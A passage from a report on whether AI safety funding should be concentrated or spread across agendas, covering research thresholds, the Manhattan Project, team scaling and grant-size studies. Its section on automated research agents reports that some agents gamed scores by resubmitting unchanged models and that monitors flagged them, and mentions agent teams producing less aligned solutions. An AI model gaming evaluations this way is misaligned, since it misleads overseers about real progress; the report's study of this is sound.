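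Nelson's approach matters for thresholds because judging an agenda can take much less effort than completing it. In the earlier example, each agenda had an even chance of being viable and a viable one needed 10 units, so a funder with 15 units had at most a 50% chance of success. Suppose 1 unit is enough to find out whether an agenda is viable. The funder can then test five agendas and put the remaining 10 units into one that passes, which gives a 97% chance of success. According to Scherer, DuPont did something similar while developing nylon, when it synthesised 81 compounds and took five of them into further experiments.

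The test has to be informative, however. If the funder learns nothing about an agenda's prospects from the first units of effort, it has spent 5 units and still has only a 50% chance. Someone who believes that early work on an agenda yields almost nothing should therefore say whether that includes information, because a failed pilot is still useful to the funder if it shows why a method can't work.

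### The Manhattan Project

The leaders of the Manhattan Project pursued several methods of building an atomic bomb at once, within a single programme that had one goal, one overall management and almost unlimited resources. People who want to concentrate AI safety research sometimes take the project as their model. *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) uses it as the main case, and Nelson had earlier used it to illustrate the value of parallel work.

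The Manhattan Project needed fissionable material and a bomb design that would work with it. According to Scherer, in 1942 the authorities supported five ways of producing the material and expected each to cost about $100 million. All five looked about equally promising. James Conant, one of the scientists who oversaw the work, warned that dropping two or three of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". The project later built plants to separate the rare isotope uranium-235 by two methods, and others to make plutonium.

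General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, asked the scientists early on how accurate their estimate of the material needed for each bomb was. They said it was right to within a factor of ten. If they estimated 100 pounds, the true figure might be anywhere from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who has to be ready for between ten and a thousand guests.

At the Los Alamos laboratory, most of the early work on the bomb went into a "gun" that would fire one piece of material into another. A smaller group worked on a backup, implosion, in which explosives crush a core from all sides. In spring 1944, the laboratory received its first plutonium from a reactor, which underwent spontaneous fission at five times the rate of earlier samples. This meant that a plutonium gun would never work, and the laboratory had no other working design for plutonium. The project had also failed to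 enrich uranium enough for the gun design.

If several agendas must all work, as a material and a design had to here, the chance of success is the product of their separate chances. A funder who can't take all of them past their thresholds should wait or find partners, because completing only some of them achieves nothing.

The laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, moved most of its resources from the plutonium gun to implosion in two weeks. The small implosion group had by then produced important findings, so the laboratory didn't have to start from nothing. A programme that had backed only the plutonium gun would have spent millions of dollars on a design that failed. By August 1945 the project had two working bombs, a uranium gun and a plutonium implosion device.

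For uranium, however, Groves added a third separation method, thermal diffusion, which the project had initially rejected as less promising. It could enrich uranium only slightly and would have failed by itself, but its product could feed the other plants. By 1945 the three methods formed a single chain, with thermal diffusion first, gaseous diffusion second and electromagnetic separation last. Lenfle considers the possibility of combining methods the main thing that earlier writers on parallel research had missed, since they had treated the methods as competitors from which managers would pick a winner.

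He also explains that this was possible because all three methods produced enriched uranium, so one plant's output could go straight into the next, and because Groves and Oppenheimer could see the whole project and had the authority to move people and money around it. AI safety agendas may sometimes combine in a similar way. A weak detector of hidden goals might be good enough to pick out the cases that a slower, more reliable method should examine. But separate teams with separate grants can't easily reorganise themselves like this, which is an argument for putting several agendas under one management rather than for choosing one agenda.

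The project is a weaker guide to how many methods a small funder should support. Its leaders could afford to take every serious candidate past its threshold, and they paid for so much overlap because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Lenfle reports that research at RAND found rapidly diminishing benefits beyond three or four parallel attempts. The same pattern appears if each attempt independently has a 50% chance of success, since the chance of at least one success rises from 50% with one attempt to 75% with two, 88% with three and 94% with four. A funder who can pay for only one full attempt can't fund a second as insurance, however sensible that would be.

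## Whether extra people and money speed up a single agenda

Oppenheimer could reassign most of his laboratory because everyone there worked for him. AI safety researchers don't work for one director, so a funder who wants to concentrate effort on one agenda has to persuade them to join something that somebody else started. Even if they join, the funder gains nothing if thirty people advance the agenda no faster than three would, whatever the shape of the returns curve.

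### Research leaders who don't stack

In 2023, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for theoretical work on AI alignment, argued that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack". If they did, four times as many highly skilled researchers would finish the job in about a quarter of the time. It seemed to him that people able to lead research each pursue their own direction, so a new leader adds another agenda and does little to speed up the existing ones. He had tried a few ways to get several such people to lead research in the same direction, and had failed.

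He illustrated the problem with what he called a "crappy toy model", in which every leader's vision would succeed, but only after 30 years of study devoted to that vision. However many leaders join, the first success still comes 30 years after the first leader began.

If he is right, a funder can't build one large agenda by hiring the leaders of ten small ones. But his toy model doesn't support spreading money either, since the extra agendas don't bring success any closer. The evidence for the model is one person's experience of a small field, and readers disputed both the model and the explanation.

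One reader objected to the fixed 30 years. Suppose each leader's time to success is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success every year (a constant hazard). Then n leaders working separately wait an average of 30/n years for the first success. They would wait just as long if they worked together on one project and made it go n times as fast, so it makes no difference how a funder divides a budget in this case.

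The reply depends on a leader being as likely to succeed in the first year as in the thirtieth. The next table gives the average number of years until the first success for three kinds of path, each of which takes a single leader 30 years on average. The path in the middle row has four stages of random length that must be completed in order.

| Path | One leader | Two, separately | Ten, separately | Ten who stack perfectly |
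|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 30 years | 30 | 30 | 30 | 3 |
| Four random stages | 30 | 22 | 12 | 3 |
| One random stage | 30 | 15 | 3 | 3 |

With four stages, ten separate leaders cut the wait by more than half, so the toy model is too pessimistic about new agendas. Ten who stacked would still be about four times as fast as ten who didn't. Failure to stack therefore slows progress most on agendas with many successive steps, where concentrating funding would have helped most.

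Other readers pointed out that research directions differ in quality and most may be dead ends, which is a reason to try several. One reader simulated draws from a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few outcomes are worth far more than the rest, and found that the value of the best draw grew roughly in proportion to the number of draws.

That result depends on a very heavy-tailed distribution. If the value of an agenda follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.1, the best of ten is worth about eight times as much as a single one, on average. With an exponent of 2, the ratio is less than three, and with a bell curve whose standard deviation is a fifth of its mean, it is only 1.3. The reader also conceded that Soares's point still holds if every direction needs a minimum amount of time.

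Some blamed incentives and management. One argued that the alignment community rewards people for inventing their own formalisms, whereas academics have to build on earlier work to get published. Another thought that good researchers shouldn't expect to be good project managers too, so a few failed attempts at coordination prove little. If they are right, a funder can increase stacking somewhat by paying for managers and favouring applicants who extend others' work.

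There were also counterexamples, since several groups were already working on mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a network performs, and on scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. Both agendas had grown a good deal over the previous couple of years. This shows that researchers will join an existing agenda when they find it promising, but the growth is weaker evidence that the work will finish sooner.

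The efforts may also be less separate than they look, because a newcomer can read what earlier researchers tried, skip what failed and start closer to a solution. If people publish their failures, a field of small agendas gets some of the benefit of pooling after a delay. One reader warned that people remember big projects in which the work of brilliant people did add up, such as the Apollo programme, and forget the National Aero-Space Plane, which took a great deal of effort and never flew.

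### Brooks on late software

Software managers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Frederick Brooks drew on his experience of managing OS/360, an IBM operating system that was late, needed more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate. He is best known for the law that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later", which he admitted was an outrageous oversimplification.

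*The Mythical Man-Month* illustrates the law with a job that should take three people four months, or 12 person-months. The first quarter of the work takes two months instead of one. If the rest of the estimate is sound, 9 person-months remain with two months left, so the manager adds two people. One of the original three spends the third month training them, leaving two to do the planned work. At least 7 person-months then remain, and more in practice, because the team had to divide the work again. Five people can't do that in a month, and Brooks reckons they finish no sooner than the original three would have.

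Training time grows in proportion to the number of newcomers. Communication time grows faster, because a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to talk. A team of two has one pair, and a team of four has six. If talking to each colleague takes up 2% of a person's working time, a team of ten does the work of 8.2 people and a team of 25 does the work of 13, but a team of 40 does the work of only about 9.

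Brooks was writing about people who join a project late. A funder who builds up a team over five years also pays to train its members, but they have time to do enough work to justify the expense.

Brooks's remedy for large projects fits what Soares saw. Brooks thought that one person, or a very few who agree, should design a system and that many others could then build it. A safety agenda may likewise have room for only one or two leaders but a dozen engineers to run their experiments. Extra money speeds up such an agenda until the leaders can't supply ideas any faster. Before making a large grant, a funder could ask the leaders what work they would give five more engineers.

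### The arithmetic of imperfect pooling

Economists describe the loss from crowding with a single number, λ. In *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (Jones and Williams, 1999), an economy produces new designs at a rate proportional to R^λ, where R is research spending and λ lies between 0 and 1. Researchers lose nothing by working at the same time if λ is 1, but when it is lower they duplicate some of each other's work. Two people may unknowingly make the same improvement, or rival firms may race for the same patent.

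The formula gives an agenda with L people an effective effort of L^λ. Multiplying that effort by m takes m^(1/λ) times as many people.

| λ | People needed to double effective effort | To triple it | To multiply it by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 3 times | 10 times |
| 0.75 | 2.5 times | 4.3 times | 22 times |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 9 times | 100 times |
| 0.2 | 32 times | 243 times | 100,000 times |

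Jones and Williams calculate a plausible lower bound of about 0.5 for λ. They multiply a return on research spending of at least 30% by research's share of output (at least 2.2%), then divide by productivity growth of 1.25% a year. They mention an estimate of about 0.2 by the economist Samuel Kortum but doubt it, partly because it relies on patent counts. These figures are for the whole American economy, where competing firms deliberately duplicate one another's work. A single well-run team should duplicate less. Nobody seems to have estimated λ for an AI safety agenda.

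Even mild crowding reduces the number of agendas completed in the example of thirty people and ten agendas, where each agenda needs 10 units of effective effort and the people have one year. With perfect pooling, they complete three agendas. If λ is 0.9, each agenda takes 13 people and they complete two. If λ is 0.75, each takes 22 and they complete one. If λ is below about 0.68, all thirty working together can't complete any. Imperfect pooling therefore strengthens the case for funding a single agenda, but only while the group can still complete one within the year.

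When returns rise smoothly, crowding can cancel out increasing returns. Suppose an agenda's cumulative hazard grows with the square of effective effort, which would normally lead a funder who needs one success to concentrate. If λ is 0.5, effective effort grows with the square root of the number of people, so the hazard grows in proportion to the number of people and it makes no difference how the funder divides them among agendas. More generally, if the cumulative hazard grows with the power k of effective effort, this funder should concentrate only if k × λ is greater than 1.

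Crowding comes from people working at the same time, so spreading the work over more years reduces it. If λ is again 0.5, thirty people working for one year produce 5.5 units of effective effort. Three people working for ten years use the same 30 person-years but produce 17.3 units, passing a threshold of 10 before the end of the sixth year. A funder who thinks it can't afford the effort an agenda needs may only need to support a small team for longer.

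### Thresholds in work and thresholds in time

The example with three people works because its threshold is an amount of work. Some thresholds are amounts of elapsed time, which money can't shorten. In an earlier essay, Soares supposed that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years. People could do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years from start to finish.

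On those figures, forty people need 25 years, with four working on the long pieces and 36 on the rest. Four thousand people also need 25 years because, although nine-tenths of the work divides easily, the long pieces that make up the other tenth still take that long.

*How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* quotes Soares as saying that the slow part of such work requires a researcher to "retreat to a mountain lair for a handful of years". His examples were Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. One reader's impression was that both men had benefited greatly from collaborating with other mathematicians, so their work may have been less solitary than Soares implied. Much of the experimental work in the AI safety catalogue looks easier to divide among researchers than either of these projects.

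When an agenda needs a minimum number of years to produce results, funders should do nearly the opposite of concentrating their money. If it needs ten years of thought by a group of three, a funder who gives it thirty people wastes 27 of them. Funders should instead start every promising agenda of this kind early, with a small team and steady funding, because more money later can't make up for a late start. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord counts this need for sequential work, or "serial depth", among the factors that determine when work is most valuable.

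The two kinds of threshold are easy to confuse. If a three-person agenda has produced nothing after four years, the team may be too small or the agenda too young. Comparing large and small teams on similar agendas of the same age would help distinguish these explanations, but a complaint that small grants achieve nothing is consistent with either.

### Whether AI research agents change this

AI agents can now do some of this research, so the supply of people might matter less. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents work on ten known failings of language models, one at a time. These included deception, sycophancy (caving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with prompts designed to bypass safety training. The research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the AI company that makes Claude Opus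 4.8, the model the agents used.

For each failing, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each would propose a training method, write it up before seeing any result, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, the chip that does most AI computing. The agent then posted its score and code to a forum that the other four could read. Monitoring software, also based on Claude, rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. The score measured what share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method closed, averaged over three to five benchmarks. The average was calculated so that a method scored zero overall if it made no progress on one of them.

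Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also outperformed the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to larger models.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They covered seven of the failings, and the agents overtook the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't treat the comparison as fair, because the researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, and because the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores.

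In one experiment, five agents working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap when they could read one another's results and 17.1% when they couldn't. Removing the literature survey cut the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. These results suggest that agents build on each other's work and on earlier research. But each figure comes from a single run, and the baselines for the two comparisons, 23.3% and 29.4%, differ by about as much as sharing results seemed to add. In a separate study on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

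When left to themselves, the agents also converged on similar methods. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods used the same published technique, so cheap agents may deepen an existing agenda without supplying new ones. *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* suggests that developers could design AI instances to think more differently from one another than the same number of people would. Chen and colleagues took a simpler approach, rejecting any proposal that an AI judge found unoriginal. In an open-ended audit, the more original method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

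An agent cost about $4 an hour, not counting the GPU, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. That difference could greatly reduce a threshold that consists mostly of labour. Suppose an agenda needs 1,000 hours of labour and $50,000 of computing before it yields anything. The threshold is $200,000 with people and $54,000 with agents, if the agents need the same number of hours. The cost of labour falls by more than a factor of 30, but the threshold falls by less than a factor of four because the cost of computing stays the same and now makes up 93% of the total. If several agendas can share the computers, agents help a funder support more agendas.

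Economists who model AI development have the same concern about computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) combines labour and research computing into one measure of effort, then applies the λ penalty to the total. The gain from extra labour depends largely on how well labour can replace computing. Suppose a project starts with 1 unit of each, and effective effort is their harmonic mean. Ten times as much labour raises it from 1 to 1.8, and unlimited labour only to 2. If effective effort is their geometric mean, ten times as much labour raises it to 3.2, and there is no ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also warns that a shortage of computing for experiments could hold up AI progress. It is also unclear how much more research a more capable AI system adds, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls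 this the hardest of its three terms to measure.

If an agenda needs a minimum amount of time to produce results, agents can shorten that time only if the experiments are short. In the 2026 trial, each agent got through about 30 methods in two days. If each method needed two days of training, 30 successive rounds would take two months, and more agents wouldn't help. Chen and colleagues expect some failings to appear only in tasks that last for days, and worry that safety will then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get. Better agents might need fewer rounds. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that AI systems could speed up research by developing better judgement about what to try, as well as by adding to the number of researchers.

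Judgement is harder to replace when no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues limit their claims to failings that existing tests can measure, and they did not check whether the gains survive extensive further training. They had a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Opus 4.8. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released version, but it was optimising against the same audit that produced the score.

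*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research is too fuzzy to check in this way. Agents could then produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a system that isn't safe. Even with benchmarks, some agents cheated. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods in the trial, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance.

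Running five agents for 48 hours costs less than $1,000, excluding GPUs. If a researcher paid $150 an hour had to spend an hour checking each of the 150 methods the agents produced, that would cost $22,500. On an agenda with no trustworthy test, most of the threshold would then be the time of people who can tell good results from bad ones, and a funder might lower it more by paying for a reliable benchmark than for more agents.

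## Measured returns to larger grants, groups and programmes

The returns curves so far have mostly come from assumptions about how research works, but some scholars have tried to measure returns by comparing what scientists, firms and teams produce with the money or people they had. Most find that output grows more slowly than funding. This is fairly good evidence against a threshold at the scale of an ordinary university grant, but much weaker evidence about how much effort it takes to solve a problem.

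### Grants to individual researchers

*Concentration or dispersal of research funding?* (Aagaard, Kladakis and Nielsen, 2019) reviewed 92 publications, 19 of which measured how grant size relates to scientific performance. In 17 of the 19, larger grants made no difference, were associated with worse performance, or brought returns that levelled off or diminished above a certain size. The other two found that more funding was associated with more citations, but neither looked for a point where returns begin to diminish. Their results are therefore compatible with the majority's, since output can keep rising with funding even as returns diminish.

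Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016), in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*, studied 12,720 university researchers in Quebec. They compared each researcher's average yearly grant funding from 1998 to 2012 with three measures of their papers from 2000 to 2013: the number of papers, how often others cited them relative to similar papers of the same year, and how many were among the 10% most cited in their sub-discipline.

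For each measure they estimated an elasticity, which is roughly the percentage by which output rises when funding rises by 1%. With an elasticity of 0.25, doubling the funding goes with 19% more output. An elasticity above 1 means increasing returns. In the table, the first figure in each pair includes all researchers and the second leaves out outliers.

| Field | Papers | Average citations | Top-cited papers |
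|---|---|---|---|
| Health | 0.25 / 0.40 | 0.23 / 0.27 | 0.24 / 0.64 |
| Natural sciences and engineering | 0.32 / 0.92 | 0.30 / 0.87 | 0.24 / 1.22 |
| Social sciences | 0.19 / 0.64 | 0.20 / 0.72 | 0.08 / 0.38 |

With all researchers included, returns diminish steeply on every measure. But in natural sciences and engineering, leaving out 60 of 3,142 researchers raises the elasticity for top-cited papers from 0.24 to 1.22, which changes sharply diminishing returns into increasing ones. The use of logarithms may partly explain this. About a fifth of all the researchers had no grants, and zero has no logarithm, so the calculation must use a small positive amount for them instead, and the elasticity depends on the amount chosen.

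The column for average citations differs from the other two because it measures citations per paper. Total citations are the number of papers multiplied by the average citations per paper, so their elasticity to funding is roughly the sum of the elasticities for those two measures. In natural sciences and engineering without the outliers, that sum is about 1.8. This figure is as fragile as the others, but it shows how much the conclusion about returns can depend on the choice of measure.

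Mongeon and colleagues also drew smoothed curves, which let the elasticity vary with the amount of funding. Almost all of them rise fastest at the lowest amounts, where a threshold would have produced a flat stretch, and more slowly after about C$50,000 a year. In natural sciences and engineering, output keeps rising until about C$300,000 a year and then falls.

Mongeon and colleagues found that the 20 best-funded researchers in natural sciences and engineering received 40 times as much funding as the rest, on average, and published five times as many papers. This comparison may overstate how sharply returns diminish, because many of the 20 were deans and heads of department, who may have lent their names to applications while others spent the money and wrote the papers.

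Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, examined 374 Canadian researchers in animal biology, chemistry, and ecology and evolution with operating grants from the same federal council. The elasticity of papers with respect to funding was 0.84 in chemistry and about 0.4 in the other two fields. For citations it ranged from 0.73 to 1.14, and none of the three estimates differed clearly from 1, so constant returns remain possible. Funding accounted for at most 28% of the differences in impact between researchers.

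They did notice a possible threshold, because impact seemed not to vary with funding below about $16,000 to $25,000 a year, but they had too few researchers to confirm it. When they left out the animal biologists below the apparent threshold, the elasticity for papers in that field rose from 0.40 to 0.98. If the threshold is real, it is so low that few AI safety funders would make a grant below it.

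Fortin and Currie also compared one large grant with two small ones. A researcher with twice the average funding could expect their best article to attract 58% more citations than the best article of a researcher with average funding, but 14% fewer than the best article from two randomly chosen researchers with average funding. Researchers with the same funding vary so much that funding a second researcher raises the expected citations of the best article more than doubling one researcher's funding does. These results support the argument for spreading funding when one success is enough.

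The study's most telling comparison may be between the same researchers at different times. Those whose funding rose from 2002–2005 to 2006–2009 did not, on average, publish more as a result. Differences in talent can't explain this, because each researcher is compared with their own earlier record, but some extra papers could have appeared after the study period ended.

### The American and Japanese studies

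The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which fund medical research, have compared output with funding several times. Aagaard and colleagues summarise five of these analyses, carried out by Jeremy Berg, a former director at the NIH, and teams led by Danthi, Doyle and Lauer.

| Analysis | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berg, 2010 | 2,938 grants in general medical sciences | Modest gains above about $250,000 to $300,000 per laboratory; falling output above about $750,000 |
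| Danthi, 2015 | 623 heart, lung and blood grants | Similar citation impact per $1 million for two sets of grants, with medians of $1.03 million and $1.87 million |
| Doyle, 2015 | 1,755 mental health grants | Diminishing returns above about $4.5 million |
| Lauer, 2015 | 6,873 cardiovascular grants | Diminishing returns in highly cited papers as total budgets grow |
| Lauer, 2017 | 71,936 NIH-funded researchers | Diminishing returns in citation impact |

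Danthi's result suggests roughly constant returns over nearly a doubling of grant size, which favours neither side. The dollar figures in the table are not directly comparable. Berg's are yearly amounts for a whole laboratory, and Doyle's are for a single grant over its full length. Some NIH studies count only direct costs, while others add institutional overheads. According to *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return*, a dollar of direct costs corresponds to about $1.50 in total, so a best size of $400,000 in a study that counts only direct costs would equal about $600,000 in one that includes overheads.

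According to *Research groups* (2015), Berg's analysis led the NIH to give applications from well-funded laboratories an additional review. *Inequalities in the distribution of National Institutes of Health research project grant funding* reports that in 2017 the NIH considered capping support for any one investigator.

Citation counts may miss new ideas, which often take years to attract notice. Ohniwa, Takeyasu and Hibino (2023), in *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics*, tried to measure novelty more directly, using 182,810 Japanese grants in life science and medicine. Librarians attach subject terms to each article in PubMed, a database of medical papers. Ohniwa and colleagues called a term "emerging" in a given year if its use was growing faster than that of 95% of terms. They called an emerging term highly successful if its use then grew at least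 tenfold over ten years, to more than 100 appearances.

Researchers with larger grants used more emerging terms, but not in proportion to the money. The best return came from grants of less than 5 million yen, or about $45,000 at 110 yen to the dollar. The abstract gives this as a yearly amount, but the grant categories that did best paid less than 5 million yen in total over three years. The average number of highly successful terms per researcher rose with grant size up to 50 million yen and then fell.

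The conclusion is weaker than the size of the sample suggests. To rank the grant categories, Ohniwa and colleagues add up the emerging terms that researchers used in the six years after their grants began, with extra weight for the highly successful ones, and divide by the grant money. They don't subtract what the researchers would have produced anyway. Suppose two researchers would each use 20 emerging terms without a grant. One gets 2 million yen, the other gets 20 million, and neither grant has any effect. The small grant still scores 10 terms per million yen, while the large one scores 1.

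Ohniwa and colleagues acknowledge another bias in their results. They count only the lead researcher's output, but larger grants tend to support more people in separate groups, so the study misses some of the output that large grants paid for.

### Costs that the grant does not cover

Output that would have appeared anyway also distorts elasticities. Suppose a professor would publish four papers in some period with no grant, and each $50,000 adds one more. Returns to the grant are constant, but doubling it from $50,000 to $100,000 raises output only from five papers to six. Papers per grant dollar fall by 40%, and the elasticity is 0.26. If a study finds an elasticity of 0.3, the low figure may therefore reflect papers that would have been written without the grant, rather than diminishing returns.

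The grants in these studies don't cover the full cost of research. The Japanese grants don't pay the lead researcher's salary. The Canadian operating grants cover supplies, students and field work, while a separate foundation pays for buildings and major equipment. Mongeon and colleagues excluded that foundation's grants, so their data omit the purchases most likely to have a threshold.

If an agenda needs 10 units of effort and a university supplies 9 of them, an outside grant of 1 unit takes it across the threshold. The data then show a small grant with an excellent return. An independent AI safety organisation that pays its own salaries, rent and computing bills would need all 10 units from its funders. The success of small grants in Quebec is therefore a better guide for a funder who supports professors than for one who supports independent organisations.

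Mongeon and colleagues also divided each project's money equally among the researchers who applied for it. Twenty people who share $2 million for one project enter the data as twenty researchers with $100,000 each, so even a highly concentrated project can look like dispersed funding. The schizophrenia consortia were similar, with many teams and many funders working on one question. Concentrating money on a few people is a different policy from concentrating it on a few agendas, and nearly all of this literature is about people.

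It is also possible that these data contain hardly any grants small enough to fail. Applicants ask for what they think they need, and reviewers tend to reject a budget that obviously can't work. The S-shaped agenda from the start of the report had a 10% chance of success with 5 units, 55% with 10 and 100% with 20. Its elasticity is about 2.5 between 5 and 10 units, but 0.86 between 10 and 20. If nobody applies for less than 10 units, a researcher who studies the resulting grants will correctly report diminishing returns and never see the steep part of the curve.

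Better researchers usually receive more money, which should make large grants look more effective than they are. Most studies found disappointing returns despite this bias, which strengthens the case against concentrating funding on elite researchers. More than half of the 24 studies of funding and performance in Aagaard and colleagues' review used statistical adjustments or matched comparisons to account for differences between researchers. One compared South African scientists who held generously funded research chairs with equally strong scientists who did not, and found that each additional publication cost 22 times as much from the chair-holders. The bias can also go the other way, because people often get their largest grants late in their careers, when they have more administration to do and may be past their most productive years.

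The case for larger grants rests mostly on argument. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) gives several reasons: past performance predicts future performance fairly well, scientists need expensive shared facilities, and small groups often lack the critical mass for ideas to build on one another. Aagaard and colleagues found that most of the literature supports smaller grants, but they thought that grants could be too small as well as too large, and that reaching a critical mass may not take very much money. They also warned that most of the evidence comes from North America and from biomedicine.

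### How large a group needs to be

Some researchers have looked for a threshold in group size instead of funding. Kenna and Berche, in a 2011 paper on critical mass, related research quality to group size, and Aagaard and colleagues cite them among the sources for the view that groups below a certain size are at a disadvantage. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* (2016) gives the usual estimate of the minimum as about five to eight members, but reports no conclusive evidence of economies of scale. *Research groups* reports that papers per member are unrelated to group size in some studies and decline with it in others, and that claims of an optimum have limited statistical support. Successful groups also attract recruits, so a group may be large because it is successful. If a researcher costs $200,000 a year, a group of five to eight costs between $1 million and $1.6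 million a year. A funder who accepts the estimate should avoid leaving a team of two on its own, but even a reliable minimum would not settle whether to put ten such groups on one agenda or spread them across ten.

Centre-of-excellence schemes, which give a chosen group one large, long grant, come closer to testing concentration. Aagaard and colleagues describe a comparison of 374 Japanese research teams, some with centre-of-excellence status, in which the funding was associated with higher output in four of eight fields. A study of 12 Scandinavian centres found that the grants did little for groups that were already among the best, and more for less recognised ones. If that pattern is general, funders who concentrate money on the most successful teams are giving it to those who will benefit least.

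### S-shaped curves on a logarithmic scale

The most direct evidence for an S-shape comes from firms. According to Bobtcheff and colleagues, a figure in Scherer's *The propensity to patent* (1983) shows a clear S-shaped relation between a business's spending on research and development and its chance of obtaining at least one patent. The study covers 4,274 lines of business, each consisting of one firm's operations in one industry. If the same relation holds for research in general, it supports the central assumption of the threshold argument.

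Bobtcheff and colleagues don't say whether the horizontal axis shows spending or the logarithm of spending. Analysts often use logarithms for firms, because the largest may spend thousands of times as much as the smallest. On a logarithmic axis, equal steps to the right multiply spending by the same factor, so a curve with diminishing returns from the first dollar can look like an S.

Suppose there is no threshold and every dollar a firm spends is equally likely to lead to a patent, with one patent per $1 million on average. The chance of at least one patent is then 1 − e^(−x), where x is spending in millions of dollars.

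| Spending | Chance of at least one patent | Points added by the last doubling | Points added per extra $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125,000 | 12% | | |
| $250,000 | 22% | 10 | 8.3 |
| $500,000 | 39% | 17 | 6.9 |
| $1 million | 63% | 24 | 4.8 |
| $2 million | 86% | 23 | 2.3 |
| $4 million | 98% | 12 | 0.6 |

The third column rises and then falls, so on a logarithmic axis the curve is steepest in the middle, with an inflection point at $1 million. For the same firms, the curve is concave throughout on an ordinary axis, because the last column falls from top to bottom.

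As with an unknown threshold, each doubling costs twice as much as the last, so returns per dollar increase only where a doubling adds more than twice as much as the one before. No doubling in the table does. But for an agenda with four successive random stages, going from 1 unit of effort to 2 adds 12 percentage points to the chance of success, and going from 2 to 4 adds 42, so its threshold would be real on either axis. Anyone relying on Scherer's figure should first apply this check to the numbers behind it.

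Even an S-shape on an ordinary axis might not reflect a threshold in the research itself. A large business runs many projects, so its chance of at least one patent approaches 100% whatever the returns to each project, which would flatten the top of the curve. A small business may invent something and not patent it, for instance because it has no patent lawyer, which would flatten the start.

Kim, Lee and Marschke (2009), in *Relation of Firm Size to R&D Productivity*, note that many studies have found more patents per research dollar in small firms than in large ones, which is evidence against increasing returns. Kim and colleagues measured research effort by the number of inventors instead of spending, because they suspected that small firms under-report their research spending and so look more productive than they are.

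### Famous programmes

The studies of grants and firms cover ordinary research, whereas people who argue for concentration usually have in mind something much larger, like the Manhattan Project. Fortin and Currie concede that some mega-projects, such as the Human Genome Project, undoubtedly had an impact, but they would rather limit the growth of such projects and leave more money for small laboratories.

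Funders can't use a list of famous successes to estimate how often concentration works. Suppose governments and companies launch 100 concentrated programmes and 10 succeed. If people remember 90% of the successes but only 10% of the failures, they will remember nine of each. The success rate among the programmes they remember will be 50%, when the true rate was 10%.

Some concentrated research programmes have failed. In the 1980s, Japan's government backed the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build a new kind of computer for artificial intelligence based on formal logic. The project had a clear goal, central direction and several years of public money, but the industry went in other directions. Its approach may have been a dead end, in which case more money would not have rescued it. A fair comparison would also need the record of dispersed research, whose successes are easy to overlook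 because they rarely have a project name.

In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration set out a plan for fusion power with several possible levels of funding. The agency expected the higher levels to produce a working reactor, sooner with more money, and the lowest level never to produce one. This is an unusually explicit claim of a threshold, from people who knew the technology.

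A yearly budget can have a threshold of this kind even when the total cost of success is fixed. Suppose the next experimental machine costs $1 billion and keeping the existing laboratories open costs $95 million a year (these figures are hypothetical and do not come from the plan). With $100 million a year, the programme can save $5 million a year and needs 200 years to pay for the machine. With $120 million it needs 40 years, and with $200 million less than ten. Doubling the budget from $100 million lets the programme save 21 times as fast, because $95 million of the original budget went to keeping the laboratories open. An AI safety organisation whose grants cover only salaries is in the same position if its agenda eventually needs a large training run.

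American fusion research did not receive the sustained funding that the more ambitious paths required, so nobody tested the plan's claim. The lack of a reactor could mean that funding stayed below the threshold, but it could equally mean that fusion is much harder than the planners thought. Cotton-Barratt used fusion as an example of a problem of radically unknown difficulty, so probably nobody knows enough to draw a firm line between budgets that would succeed and budgets that never would. Planners who expect to receive the money also have a reason to draw that line above their current budget.

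### What a proper test would need

None of these studies measures whether a problem was solved. A team can publish steadily on a method that never works, or publish little for years before succeeding, as we would expect if progress had a threshold. Teams accumulate papers and citations both below and above a threshold, so those counts may not change much when a team crosses it.

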